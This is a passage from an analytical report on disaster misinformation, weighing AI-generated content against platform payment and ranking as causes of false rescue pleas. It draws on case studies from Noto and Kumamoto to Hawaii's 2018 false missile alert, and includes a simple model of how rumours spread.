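If payment is a large part of the problem, one possible remedy is to make platforms stop paying for certain posts. *災害時のデジタル空間における情報流通について*, a July 2026 briefing paper from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, summarises the debate over this idea. A working group advised caution about a general duty, because it would restrict expression and earnings and because harmful content has no clear definition. The group saw a better case for a rule limited to disasters. That rule would have to specify which services and posts it covers, how long it lasts and how it treats people posting from abroad, the last of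 which would have mattered most at Noto.

### Kumamoto in July 2026

The next earthquake to compare struck Kumamoto at 16:27 on 28 July 2026 (Cabinet Office, 2026). It hit the same prefecture as the 2016 earthquake and came two and a half years after Noto, when AI tools were much better and cheaper. Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reported in *熊本強震後假消息滿天飛* that invented pleas for help and AI-made disaster videos filled Japanese social media within two days.

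The best-known plea, with more than 300,000 views, followed the pattern from Noto in pairing a short text with a nonexistent address. No report suggests that writing it required AI.

AI had a clearer part in the pictures and videos. The fake news broadcast about an explosion at a shopping mall concerned a real event. The earthquake had caused an explosion there that had killed at least six people by 30 July. The video could mislead viewers about what had happened, but it was unlikely to send rescuers to a place where nobody needed them. The old Noto footage that recirculated as new also showed a shopping mall and would have had much the same effect.

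Other people altered genuine photographs. A resident of Hikawa, one of the two municipalities with the strongest shaking, had let the press show his face and name so that people would understand the destruction. His house had collapsed on his younger brother, who survived. *Fake Images of Kumamoto Earthquake Spread Online* (News On Japan, 2026) reports that somebody altered a published photograph of him, apparently with AI, and that the result spread online. An AI-altered version of a disaster photograph from the Mainichi newspaper also circulated, and the headline of *지진 피해자 두 번 울린 AI 조작* (정, 2026) mentions legal action. Such images are cruel to the victims, but unlike a false address, they give a call centre nothing to act on.

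AI has also led to false claims that real footage is fake, which were rare in 2016. J-CAST News' *「Twitterを返して」熊本地震の重要情報が埋もれるXがダメすぎ* (2026) reports that people asked an AI tool about genuine-looking videos from Kumamoto and spread its answer that the videos were AI-generated. The disaster psychologist Reo Kimura warns that people increasingly doubt real pictures of damage (Kimura, in *Disaster misinformation raises stakes for Japan's social media users*). A count of fake videos would miss these claims, but they may be the more serious problem for a rescue service, because someone can be left under the rubble when nobody believes a true report.

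Not all the generated material was false. An evacuee in the town of Mifune used generative AI on her phone to build an online notice board listing reopened shops and places handing out food, according to Jiji Press's *Generative AI Aiding Quake Relief in Kumamoto*. The board went live within hours of her having the idea.

NICT, the police and the fire service do not appear to have published a count of false rescue requests for the 2026 earthquake. Police in neighbouring Fukuoka issued a leaflet warning about pleas for help from non-existent addresses and about pictures from past disasters, neither of which requires AI, but they gave no numbers (Fukuoka Prefectural Police, 2026).

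False reports have also become harder to count. NICT's public trial of D-SUMM ended in March 2024. According to J-CAST News, X effectively closed a scheme that let researchers collect up to ten million posts a month for free. It also limited free automated posting to 1,500 messages a month, after which many accounts that posted automatic earthquake alerts shut down. So X lost accurate posts at the same time as it began paying for popular ones. Even if the number of false posts had stayed the same, a person searching X for news of Kumamoto would have seen a larger share of false posts than ten years earlier.

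The only rumour with published counts for both Noto and Kumamoto is the claim that the earthquake was man-made. X counted about 100,000 posts mentioning an "artificial earthquake" after Noto. According to a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, a 2026 search with Meltwater, a media-monitoring tool, found about 10,000 on the day of the Kumamoto earthquake and 38,000 the day after. Many of these posts argued against the claim.

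The two counts used different methods and covered different periods, so they cannot show a fall, but they give no sign of a rise. According to a headline quoted in the ministry's briefing paper, Jiji Press also reported fewer posts about artificial earthquakes after an official warning in April 2026 than after an earlier warning of the same kind. But a conspiracy theory of this sort may be a poor test of AI's effect on false reports, because people can believe it without evidence and so AI-generated evidence adds little.

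### How much of the rise AI can explain

Comparing AI-generated with recycled material gives a rough upper limit on the increase. Among the X posts with volunteers' notes that Chrysidis and colleagues studied, AI-generated material made up 16% of the image posts and 13% of the video posts. If none of the people behind these AI posts would otherwise have used old material, such as a photograph from an earlier event, then AI increased the number of misleading image posts by about a fifth and the number of misleading video posts by about 15%.

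The real addition was probably smaller, since some people would have found another picture if AI had not been available. But the AI share was growing, and the collection covers every subject, not only disasters, so the share could well be higher in a flood or an earthquake in late 2026. Still, an increase of this size is small compared with the rise in false pleas between 2016 and 2024, which happened when AI pictures were much less common than they are now.

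The ministry's briefing paper, written before the Kumamoto earthquake, gives similar evidence for Japan. It sorts press reports of false information in disasters by type. Under misleading footage, it lists AI videos only for heavy rain. For earthquakes and tsunamis in Japan, it lists footage from other disasters, although its entry on earthquakes abroad includes AI images. The list has no counts and depends on what journalists recognised and chose to report. After Kumamoto, the entry for earthquakes in Japan would also include AI videos.

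The Chinese cases from the summer of 2026 are harder to dismiss, because some of the AI-made flood reports disrupted emergency work. But the cases are weak evidence of how common such rumours are. The number of people punished depends on how hard the authorities look and which cases they publicise, so a police campaign would produce the same headlines as a real increase.

So far, the attention view explains the number of reports better than the scale view. False rescue requests on X increased sharply between 2016 and 2024, but AI's share of the increase was probably small, because copying and payment for views explain so much of it. By 2026, generated pictures and videos were clearly more common, and some of them replaced old footage.

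The scale view could still be right about written pleas, because nobody has counted the ones that are false, original and plausible. NICT could test this by repeating its count on posts from July 2026 and comparing the false pleas with the fire service's records of empty addresses. If most of the false pleas were again copies, or gave addresses that do not exist, AI would have changed little. Many differently worded pleas for real houses where nobody needed help would be the first good evidence for the scale view.

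## Who sees disaster rumours and how long they last

A false report adds to a service's work only if someone sees it and acts on it during the emergency. Several research teams measured how rumours spread on Twitter in emergencies before generative AI was common, when the company still let outsiders collect posts in bulk. Their results provide a baseline for judging what generated content has changed.

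### Spread before generative AI

*Twitter Under Crisis* (Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo, 2010) examined how false rumours and confirmed news spread on Twitter after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile in February 2010. The counts appear in a later article by the same team, *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*. From 4.7 million tweets posted in the first four days, the team chose seven reports that proved true and seven that proved false, each with roughly 1,000 tweets or more. They then sorted the distinct tweets by whether the writer affirmed, denied or questioned the report. For the true reports, 97% of tweets affirmed them. For the false ones, 32% affirmed, 54% denied and 14% questioned.

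That average depends heavily on one case. A rumoured tsunami warning for Valparaíso drew 605 of the 836 denials. Without it, 52% of the tweets about false rumours affirmed them and only 26% denied them. A false report of looting in parts of Santiago drew 218 affirming tweets and two denials. The team excluded identical copies, so the figures measure how writers reacted, not how many people saw each rumour. One of the true reports was of a tsunami that hit the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao. Twitter users reported it quickly, but the authorities at first ignored it, so official silence was a poor sign that a report was false.

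The next year, a rumour about toxic rain in Japan spread widely without a famous person behind it. The great earthquake of 11 March 2011 led to a fire and explosions among gas tanks at an oil company's site on Tokyo Bay. At about 6 p.m., posts began warning people nearby that harmful chemicals would fall with the rain and that they should carry umbrellas and raincoats. In *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake*, Takayasu, Sato and colleagues (2015) analysed all of the roughly 179 million Japanese-language tweets from the following six days and found that 38,226 users had spread the warning. One early source had only about 360 followers, and several people posted the same claim at almost the same time. The most copied version got 2,078 retweets, about 5% of all the tweets that spread the rumour.

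Someone posted a correction within 90 minutes, but the rumour kept growing that evening. It declined sharply after the city hall of Urayasu, near the tanks, denied it at about 3 p.m. the next day, and by that night it had almost vanished. It was active for a little over a day.

Fake pictures of Hurricane Sandy spread mainly through a few Twitter accounts. In *Faking Sandy*, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues searched 1.8 million tweets about the 2012 storm for eight fake pictures, including sharks in flooded streets. They found 10,350 tweets containing the pictures, 86% of which were retweets. Thirty accounts were responsible for 90% of the retweets. The pictures circulated for about 12 hours before sharing jumped within an hour, again because of a few users. Only 11% of the retweet links were between users and accounts they followed, which suggests that people found the pictures more through search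 or trending topics than through the accounts they followed.

The two rumours may have spread differently because only one was a call to action. A shark in a street is a spectacle that one popular account can show to a large audience. The toxic-rain warning began with a request to spread it and told people how to protect themselves, so tens of thousands of ordinary users had a reason to repeat it. A false rescue plea is more like the rain warning, so it may also spread without a popular account.

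Rumours' lifetimes also varied widely after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) traced three false rumours through 10.6 million tweets. Posts naming a missing student as a suspect rose from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes within about 20 minutes, then faded within a few hours of the FBI naming the real suspects. A claim that the American government had staged the attack drew only 3,793 tweets, but it picked up again at the end of the week, after police had caught the surviving suspect. A story that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the race drew 90,668 tweets and continued at a low level after people had stopped correcting it. The dataset missed tweets at the busiest moments, so the true peaks were probably higher.

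The story of the girl is useful for judging AI because people wrote many versions of it by hand. The post that first attached a photograph got only 33 retweets in the collection. The story spread because other people retold it, and the collected tweets about it contained 3,275 distinct texts.

iRevolution's *Analyzing Fake Content on Twitter During Boston Marathon Bombings* (2013), a separate analysis of nearly 8 million tweets about the bombing, found that rumours and fake content made up 29% of what went viral. Rapid spread is not new either. Starbird and colleagues cite a 2010 finding that half of all retweets came within an hour of the original tweet. That is at least as fast as the figure Beaty uses for recent viral posts, which is half of all engagement in under two hours.

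All these figures describe rumours that spread widely. Takayasu and colleagues chose the largest of more than 30 that circulated that week, and the Chilean study left out anything with far fewer than 1,000 tweets. *Modeling the spread of fake news on Twitter*, another analysis of the 2011 earthquake, started with 80 false stories and kept 19, including the claim that an iodine mouthwash protects against radiation, which drew 2,421 posts. A typical false post probably reaches far fewer people and disappears sooner than any of these rumours.

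### What a steady supply does

Takayasu and colleagues also built a model of the toxic-rain rumour, which they adapted from models of infectious disease. It divides users into those who have not met the rumour, those who believe it and may post it, and those who know it is false. While few people have heard the rumour, a simpler equation is enough:

dI/dt = (b − g)I + s

Here I is the number of active spreaders. Each spreader recruits b new ones per hour, and a fraction g of spreaders stop each hour. The term s is the number of people who start spreading the rumour each hour without getting it from a current spreader, for example because they invented a version or found an old one.

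If b is smaller than g and nobody adds new posts, the rumour dies out. In a hypothetical example where b is 0.4, g is 0.5 and 100 people start spreading the rumour at once, the number of active spreaders halves about every seven hours, and about nine remain after a day. With a steady supply of new spreaders, the number settles at I = s/(g − b), where dI/dt is zero. If s is 100 new spreaders an hour, that level is 100/0.1, or 1,000, for as long as the supply lasts. If people lose interest faster, so that g is 0.9, the level is 100/0.5, or 200.

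| Recruiting rate (b) | Stopping rate (g) | New spreaders per hour (s) | Spreaders in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 100 | 2,000 |

The last two rows matter most for the argument about AI. Doubling the supply doubles the number of spreaders, which is consistent with the scale view. But raising the recruiting rate by an eighth, from 0.4 to 0.45, has the same effect. A platform's ranking system that shows each post to slightly more people can therefore increase the number of spreaders as much as a tool that doubles the number of posts. If b rises above g, the equation no longer applies, and the rumour grows without any new supply until it runs out of people who have not heard it.

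Real data show something like s. To reproduce the toxic-rain rumour, Takayasu and colleagues had to add bursts of recruitment that did not depend on how many rumour posts were circulating. They attributed one burst, at about 9:30 p.m., to news of the explosions, and another, at about 5:30 the next morning, to a single well-connected user. They also had to fit the rates separately for seven periods, so treating b and g as constant is a simplification.

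The equation also treats all spreaders alike, but 30 accounts were responsible for most of the spread of the Sandy pictures. In such cases, new posts matter mainly as extra chances for one of those accounts to share something. AI increases those chances only if large accounts are short of material, and the old footage and stories that circulated after the Kumamoto earthquake suggest they are not.

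Generated content could still affect the spread of rumours in other ways. Better targeting would raise b, because people are more likely to pass on something about their own town. Fresh versions of an old claim would lower g, because people tire of a claim more slowly when it keeps changing.

### Local detail, language and imitation

AI-generated pictures can combine a real disaster with invented local detail. After Typhoon Tino hit the Philippine province of Cebu, a viral picture showed flooded communities below a partly deforested mountain with unfinished buildings on it. The picture was AI-generated, according to Vera Files' *Circulating photo of ‘Cebu is drowning’ AI-GENERATED*. The flooding was real, but the scene on the slope seems designed to assign blame for it. A picture like this could increase anger at officials or builders, but it contains no request for rescue.

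In the Kumamoto case, the fake news broadcast, which its makers styled as a bulletin from a real broadcaster, according to 설, got tens of thousands of views on YouTube. On X, the short false plea for rescue got more than 300,000 views, and the claimed prediction, which included a map, got 3.4 million. The comparison is rough because the two platforms count views differently, but the fake broadcast, which most clearly needed AI, got the fewest views of the three.

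Conspiracy theories were viewed as widely as predictions. According to Jiji Press' *Expert Warns of Disinformation over Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026), a post on X blaming human action for the earthquake appeared five hours after the shock and drew more than two million views in two days. The Straits Times describes a post from the same day that had about three million views by 5 August and came from someone who had shared false claims about earthquakes before. If these are the same post, it got at least two-thirds of its first week's views in two days, so it lasted about as long as rumours did before AI.

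Models can translate a rumour instantly, but it can still take weeks to spread in another language. 台灣事實查核中心, Taiwan's fact-checking centre, examined an AI-generated picture of bears blocking the road into Yellowstone National Park. The caption implied that the bears had sensed a coming event that scientists could not yet detect. The picture had circulated in English for about a month before a Chinese translation spread. Another English version used the same picture with a caption that placed the bears on a highway in Missouri, more than a thousand kilometres away.

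Some of the material is clearly aimed at people far from the disaster. In April 2026 a Bluesky account posted a video, captioned in English, of a horse protecting its owner after an earthquake in Japan. The video showed signs of being AI-generated, and fact-checkers found no reports of such an event, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Horse Protecting Owner After Earthquake In Japan Is AI-Generated* (2026). Viewers abroad have no reason to call a Japanese fire station about it. Distant readers matter more when a post asks for help. After the false plea from Wajima in 2024, someone outside the disaster area alerted the city government.

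Imitating an official body may be the most serious kind of targeting, because people rely on official names when they cannot check a claim themselves. Urayasu city hall's denial of the toxic-rain rumour was retweeted 21,204 times, about ten times as often as the most copied version of the rumour. A convincing forgery in a city's name could exploit the same trust. People already make such forgeries during emergencies, such as the AI-generated police press conference after the Bondi Beach shooting, but one example is not enough to show how far they usually spread.

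Many impersonators want money. The Japan Fact-check Center reports that since about July 2026, people in Japan have received e-mails that falsely claim to come from the Tokyo police's cybersecurity headquarters and urge them to follow a link. Those e-mails are unrelated to the Kumamoto earthquake. After the earthquake, though, Fukuoka police warned of e-mails and text messages appealing for donations, and of posts asking for money through a QR code. They asked people to report anything suspicious to a local police station or to the police advice line, #9110. If people follow that advice, most of the extra work stays away from emergency numbers.

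### Variants, chatbots and the return of the lion

A correction usually answers one version of a claim, and a new version can keep spreading after it. People produced thousands of versions of the Boston story about the girl without AI. With AI, one person can now do the same, and a determined person can keep adding versions for days, whereas a crowd loses interest. But versions that nobody recruits others to share add only to s, which has little effect in the equation when people lose interest quickly.

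Posts also tend to stay online. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. Earlier researchers had labelled 694 of 12,301 hurricane posts (about 6%) and 471 of 9,456 wildfire posts (about 5%) as containing false information. When Yao and colleagues went back for these posts, 75% of the hurricane posts and 83% of the wildfire posts were still available. False posts contained an average of 1.75 false claims in the hurricane set and 1.43 in the wildfire set, so a reply that corrects one claim can leave another uncorrected. Few people may read a two-year-old Reddit post, but search engines and chatbots can still find it.

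When a chatbot confirms a rumour to someone trying to check it, g falls, because that person might otherwise have stopped sharing the rumour. A chatbot can also start a rumour, as Grok could have done with its false all-clear during the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025. Alerts, evacuation orders and casualty figures change by the hour, and a chatbot may rely on an old web page or training data from before the event.

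Yao and colleagues faced this problem when they used the language model GPT-5.1 to find false claims in the Reddit posts. The model's training data ended in September 2024 and contained little about the disasters, so the researchers had it search the web for evidence. They also had it recheck its results, because mistakes in searching or reasoning could lead it to label a true claim as false. The AI tool that people consulted about genuine-looking videos from Kumamoto may have made the same kind of error.

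These incidents do not show how often chatbots are wrong. A chatbot that reads the current official page can also end a rumour early, by answering a worried person who would otherwise have shared it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how fast the event is changing and how often the chatbot checks for updates. The risk of a wrong answer is highest in the first hours, when official pages are out of date or do not yet exist.

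Old rumours return without AI, as the escaped-lion rumour from the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake shows. In January 2026, 埼玉県警察 (2026), the police force of Saitama Prefecture, issued a leaflet on false information in disasters, using as its example an angry post complaining that the earthquake had let a lion loose from a nearby zoo. Six months later another earthquake struck Kumamoto, and Taiwan's Central News Agency reported the rumour's return less than 11 hours after the shock. SETN, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported that officials called the story false and warned that it could hinder rescue work.

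This rumour lasted ten years but was dormant for most of that time. It only makes sense after an earthquake near a zoo, and people who remember the earlier hoax can reject it quickly. Old footage is harder to recognise. Elmas (2026) reports in *Old Japan disaster videos recycled after recent earthquake* that people shared videos of tsunami waves from 2011 and 2024 after an earthquake off Japan on 20 April 2026. The clips, which also reached Australian users, show real tsunamis in the right country, so someone looking for signs of fakery would find none.

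People could have used AI to generate new evidence for the lion rumour, as they did for old fears about Fukushima, but reports of the rumour's return in 2026 describe the old story and do not mention new pictures.

### Ranking and large accounts

Supporters of the attention view have a good reply to worries about targeting and variants. Whatever a model produces, a platform's ranking system and its most-followed accounts largely decide who sees it. The most detailed recent evidence is in *Extreme Weather* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that wants tougher rules for platforms. The report covers 300 misleading posts about extreme weather from April 2023 to April 2025, with 100 from X, 100 from YouTube and 100 from Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Together they had 221 million views. On X, 88% of the posts came from verified accounts, and these posts got 99.8%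 of the views. Verification on X costs between $3 and $40 a month and includes higher ranking.

The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones posted 44 false or misleading messages on X about the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, including claims that emergency workers were confiscating food. These messages got 408 million views, compared with about 33 million for relevant posts by ten emergency organisations and about 148 million for those by ten major news outlets.

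The way the centre chose its posts weakens the general conclusion. Researchers ranked posts from known climate-change deniers by likes and took the top ones that were misleading. Such a sample will consist mostly of posts by popular accounts, whatever happens on the rest of the platform, so it cannot show what share of all false posts came from small accounts, or how many people saw those. Ranking by likes also missed some of the most viewed posts, since Jones's 44 messages had nearly twice as many views as the whole sample of 300.

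The comparison with emergency organisations shows that false claims can get far more views than official ones on one platform, but not that people in the fire's path missed official advice. Jones's viewers could be anywhere in the world, and a Los Angeles resident who ignored the fire department on X may have got its advice from television or a phone alert.

The study's test of YouTube is better evidence about ranking. Researchers opened each of the 100 misleading videos without logging in, so that viewing history would not affect the results, and recorded the top five recommendations. For 30 of the videos, at least one recommended video contained further misleading claims about weather or climate. Viewers of those videos could be offered more false claims without searching for them or following a particular person.

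Large accounts mostly spread a different type of rumour from the ones that send crews to empty houses. The posts in the study blamed weather weapons, accused officials of withholding aid and said firefighters had failed to act. Such rumours can still obstruct a response by making people hostile to it. Neither of two cases reported in *Popular, Profitable, and False*, from ASIS, an association of security professionals, required AI-generated content. In October 2024, the American disaster agency FEMA paused work in parts of North Carolina to assess threats against its staff. In 2020, rumours about arsonists in Oregon led civilians who favoured an armed response to set up roadblocks and question evacuees.

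The attention view is mostly right about reach. The toxic-rain rumour shows that a large account is not always necessary for a rumour to spread widely, and the more recent cases suggest that ranking and payment for views have more influence than AI on which false posts become popular. The main evidence against this view is that Chrysidis and colleagues found AI images over-represented among the most viral posts. That could mean generated pictures attract more attention, or that large accounts like to use them.

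Total views may be the wrong measure for a call centre. A false plea that 300 people read in the affected town could lead to more calls than a conspiracy theory with three million views worldwide. In *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015) included location among the measures they used to compare four Boston rumours, but platforms' published view counts do not include it. X could probably estimate how many of the 300,000 views of the false Kumamoto plea came from people in the prefecture, and how many came while crews were still searching for survivors.

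## How often alarmed people call for help or go to hospital

Even if X published how many people near Kumamoto saw the false plea for rescue, the fire service would still need to know what share of them phoned. No published study appears to have measured how often people who see an AI-generated disaster rumour call for help or go to hospital, or to have linked generated content to the number of calls or patients a service received. The nearest evidence comes from older alarms after which somebody counted calls or patients: an official mistake in Hawaii in 2018, real events in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 and Tokyo in 1995, and a rumour during a real epidemic in Iran in 2020.

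### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning to phones, televisions and radios across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and people should take shelter at once. He had mistaken a drill for a real attack, according to Senate testimony by an official at the US Federal Communications Commission (McGinnis 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). The agency denied the threat on social media at 8:20 but did not correct the alert on phones until 8:45.

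There was no missile, so almost all the extra calls that morning were reactions to the message. Two counties published their 911 calls hour by hour:

| Area | 7–8 a.m. | 8–9 a.m. | 9–10 a.m. | Abandoned calls, 8–9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii County (the largest island) | 35 | 836 | 131 | 187 |
| Maui | 24 | 715 | 56 | 70 |
| Molokai | 4 | 150 | 6 | 14 |

Calls rose to between 24 and 38 times the previous hour's number (Hawaii County, 2018; Maui County, 2018), and on Maui and Molokai the surge ended within an hour. On the largest island, the hour of the surge accounted for about an eighth of January's abandoned calls, in which the caller hung up before anyone answered (Hawaii County, 2018).

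Counts of 911 calls on Oahu, where most of the state's people live, conflict. Civil Beat's *False Missile Threat Mistakenly Triggered As Part Of Internal Drill* (2018) reports that Honolulu's police chief said the same day that her dispatch centre had received more than 5,500 calls, of which staff answered about 3,000 and about 1,900 dropped. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Honolulu’s 911 system overwhelmed during panic* gives more than 5,000 calls and about 2,500 callers who could not get through. Two months later, the police put the number of 911 calls about the alert at about 2,000, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Confusion, relief, anger in 911 calls during Oahu missile scare* (2018). Redialling may explain part of the gap, because each attempt counts as a separate call. The later figure may also cover only the calls that staff answered. Oahu's civilian 911 centres took about 2,800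 calls a day in 2017, so 5,500 calls is roughly two days' worth.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how often people called. The state's review of the incident, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), lists a population of over 1.4 million and about 200,000 visitors on any day. The three areas in the table received about 1,640 more calls in the hour of the alert than in the hour before. Adding Oahu's 2,000 to 5,500 calls brings the total to between 3,600 and 7,100 calls from 1.6 million people, a rate of about 0.2% to 0.45%. This leaves out calls from Kauai, a smaller island. The largest island, with about 200,000 residents and 800 extra calls, had a rate of 0.4%.

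The true rate could be lower, because some people may have called more than once. It could also be higher, because some people never got the message. McGinnis lists phones that were switched off, out of range, too old to receive alerts or set to refuse them.

It is also unclear how well the rate applies to rumours. An official warning of imminent death, sent directly to people's phones, is far more credible than a stranger's post, so a typical rumour would probably produce a lower rate. But people who received the alert had little reason to call, because it told them to shelter and dispatchers could not stop a missile. Someone who believes a post about children trapped in a flooded house has a much better reason to call.

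Many callers wanted information rather than help. Honolulu police released 24 recordings as a representative sample. In one, made two minutes after the alert, a woman told to turn on her television replied that she didn't own one, and the dispatcher answered, "We don't have the answer either." Dispatchers in Hawaii County took 1,119 calls related to the warning, and 569 of them, just over half, came after the correction at 8:45, according to figures in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. The county's 911 log lists only 967 calls between 8 and 10 a.m., so the total must include later calls or calls to other police numbers. Some of the late callers in the Honolulu sample were simply angry, including a man who rang at 8:48 and apologised after the dispatcher explained how busy the lines were.

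Accounts differ on why so many calls failed. The FCC's final report found that congestion kept many 911 calls from connecting, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). Hara's review concluded that officials could not reach one another because mobile networks were saturated. But the mobile companies told the FCC that their networks were not significantly affected, according to Inside Towers' *Lessons Learned Over Hawaii’s False Missile Alert*. FCC investigators concluded that callers had trouble reaching the emergency management agency because it had too few people to answer its phones.

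Very few of the alarmed people needed an ambulance. Honolulu, with nearly a million people, had 29 medical calls in the hour after the missile alert, according to a digest of local news in Hawaii Free Press, and some of them would probably have come on any Saturday. The mayor knew of no injuries. By contrast, people made thousands of calls to the police. Hardly anyone had a reason to go to hospital, because a hospital could not tell them whether a missile was coming.

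### Radiation in Goiânia and sarin in Tokyo

In September 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia opened a machine that a cancer clinic had abandoned, and its radioactive caesium spread through homes and junkyards. The authorities recognised the accident on 29 September, cordoned off several areas overnight and sent people who might be contaminated to the Olympic stadium. Rumours spread that night, and people woke to find streets closed without a coherent explanation, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988). Hundreds of people who had heard about the accident were soon waiting at the stadium to be checked with a radiation detector, the only way to tell whether they were contaminated. At first only five people were available for radiation protection, and they were too busy to keep proper records until the third day.

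Staff checked about 112,000 people and found contamination in 249, or one in 450. Twenty people went to hospital and four died. In a later inquiry, Brazilian technicians found that 74% of those checked had come on their own because they feared radiation. That is about 83,000 people, or roughly 8% of a city of about a million.

This is about twenty times the rate in Hawaii, but the two figures measure different things. The screening in Goiânia lasted about two months, while the Hawaiian surge lasted about an hour. The danger in Goiânia was real, and people could not see it or rule it out for themselves. The Chernobyl disaster had happened the year before, and the IAEA attributes much of the fear to that association. Some of the 83,000 would have come without any rumours, but nobody can say how many. The 8% therefore reflects fear after a confirmed accident with poor official information, not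 the share of people who act on a rumour.

According to the IAEA's account, the team at the stadium had found 249 people with detectable contamination by 3 October, four days after screening began. The account gives the same number for the whole accident. If both figures are right, staff checked most of the 112,000 people without finding another case. The screening still reassured people, and staff could not have known beforehand that they would find no more cases. But a service in that position has to keep specialists at work for weeks on people who are almost certainly safe.

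The 1995 Tokyo subway attack is the standard example of a hospital surge after a chemical release. On 20 March, members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect released the nerve agent sarin on trains during the morning rush hour. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) gives 12 deaths, 54 severe injuries, 980 moderate cases and more than 5,000 people who sought medical help. The dead and severely injured made up just over 1% of the total, and about four in five people had mild symptoms or none.

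Those four in five cannot be assumed to have been low-risk patients. Sarin constricts the pupils at low doses, so someone who had breathed it in could still be well enough to walk into a hospital. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* reports lasting effects and states that 6,226 people filed injury reports with the police. *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* reports that about 5,500 people became ill. Counts of people who sought help, filed a report or became ill differ because they measure different things, and none of them separates frightened people from mildly poisoned ones.

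Nobody can calculate what share of alarmed people in Tokyo called for help or went to hospital, because nobody knows how many were in the affected stations or heard about the attack that morning and wondered about their own symptoms. The case also provides no direct evidence about rumours, but it does show that in a real release, minor cases and worried people can outnumber serious cases by dozens to one. A crowded emergency department with few serious cases is therefore not evidence of a hoax.

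### Methanol in Iran

Of the four cases, only the Iranian poisonings of 2020 involved a false claim circulating among the public. The claim was that alcohol or disinfectant worked against COVID-19. People went to hospital because of what they drank, not because they were frightened, so even a small number of believers could create a lot of work.

The number who acted on the advice looks small. In the thirteen-centre study, 142 of the 795 patients, less than a fifth, had not been drinking for recreation, and some of those may not have been following the advice either.

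Nobody recorded how many Iranians heard the claim, so the share who acted on it is unknown. That share would also miss any recreational drinkers who were harmed only because the rumour changed what was on sale. Counting believers can seriously understate the harm done by rumours that give advice.

### Why panic is rare and phone lines still fill

Hara's review says that the Hawaiian alert "confused, panicked, and angered" the public, and McGinnis told senators that it caused "widespread panic". Sociologists use the word more narrowly. In Enrico Quarantelli's early work, panic means losing control of oneself and fleeing without regard for anyone else. By that standard, there was little panic in Hawaii. Civil Beat reports that students hurried out of their dormitories, some motorists ran red lights, others parked inside a road tunnel for shelter, and a golfer drove his cart through the streets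 to a hospital. But many people telephoned their relatives, and a tourist in Waikiki reasoned with his party that there wasn't much anyone could do. Two ambulance crews stayed with their patients until the all-clear. People who took shelter were also following the alert's instructions.

People also tend to check a warning before they act on it, which sociologists call "milling". Big Island Video News (2018) describes friends and relatives messaging one another to ask whether the alert was real. This behaviour is some evidence for the attention view, because people who check first will often find that a rumour is false and never call for help.

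People can also call 911 to check whether a warning or rumour is true. When friends know nothing and officials have not yet spoken, an emergency number is one of the few places where a person will answer. Governing's *During False Nuclear Missile Alert, 911 Told Callers to Watch CNN* reports that Honolulu's operators at first told callers to turn on CNN. The finding that people check before they act is therefore less reassuring for a call centre than for a hospital. Chatbots may now answer some of these questions, which would reduce calls if the answers were right.

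The research on panic is therefore compatible with the overloaded phone lines. At most 5 in every 1,000 people in Hawaii called 911 that morning after the phone alert about an incoming missile, but their calls were enough to overwhelm the call centres. The table below applies three follow-through rates to audiences of different sizes. The highest is the rate on Hawaii's largest island, and the other two are hypothetical.

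| Local people who see the rumour | Calls if 1 in 100,000 phones | Calls if 1 in 10,000 phones | Calls if 1 in 250 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fewer than 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 4,000 |

Ten extra calls in an hour would hardly matter to a centre like Fairfax County's, which averages about 115 calls an hour. Four hundred would more than quadruple its load, and the effect on waiting times would depend on how many staff were on duty. The table also shows why the number of views is a poor guide to the number of calls. If a tenth of the 300,000 views of the false Kumamoto plea each came from a different person in the area, these rates would give anywhere from 0 to 120 calls.

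A rumour can't easily reach a million local people. Hawaii's alert did because the state could send it to almost every phone at once. Most rumours spread over hours, so the calls they prompt would also be less concentrated. From these figures, I estimate that a successful local rumour would prompt a few dozen calls if the attention view is right about reach, but nobody has the data to confirm this.

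### Calls that generated content has caused

The "homeless man" prank of October 2025, in which people sent relatives fake pictures of a stranger in the home, is the best-documented case of AI-generated content leading people to call the police. No total seems to exist for the calls or for the people who received such a picture.

The prank shows that the follow-through rate depends heavily on who is counted as the audience. Millions of people may have watched the videos on TikTok, knowing they were a joke, and had no reason to call anyone. The person who received the picture knew the sender, recognised the room and had an urgent reason to phone. If 1,000 people played the trick and one recipient in 50 called the police, there would be 20 calls, a rate of 2% among recipients and practically zero among viewers. Those 20 calls would also take up more police time than 20 calls asking whether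 a missile is real, because police usually send officers when someone reports an intruder.

In disasters, the closest equivalent is a false plea that appears to come from a particular neighbour or relative. No report of the Noto or Kumamoto earthquakes describes a plea of this kind made with AI. The known false pleas came from strangers, and the Japanese authorities do not appear to have published a count of the calls that followed.

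How often alarmed people call for help or go to hospital does not matter when a false report goes straight to an emergency service, as with the Soweto picture or a call made with a synthetic voice.

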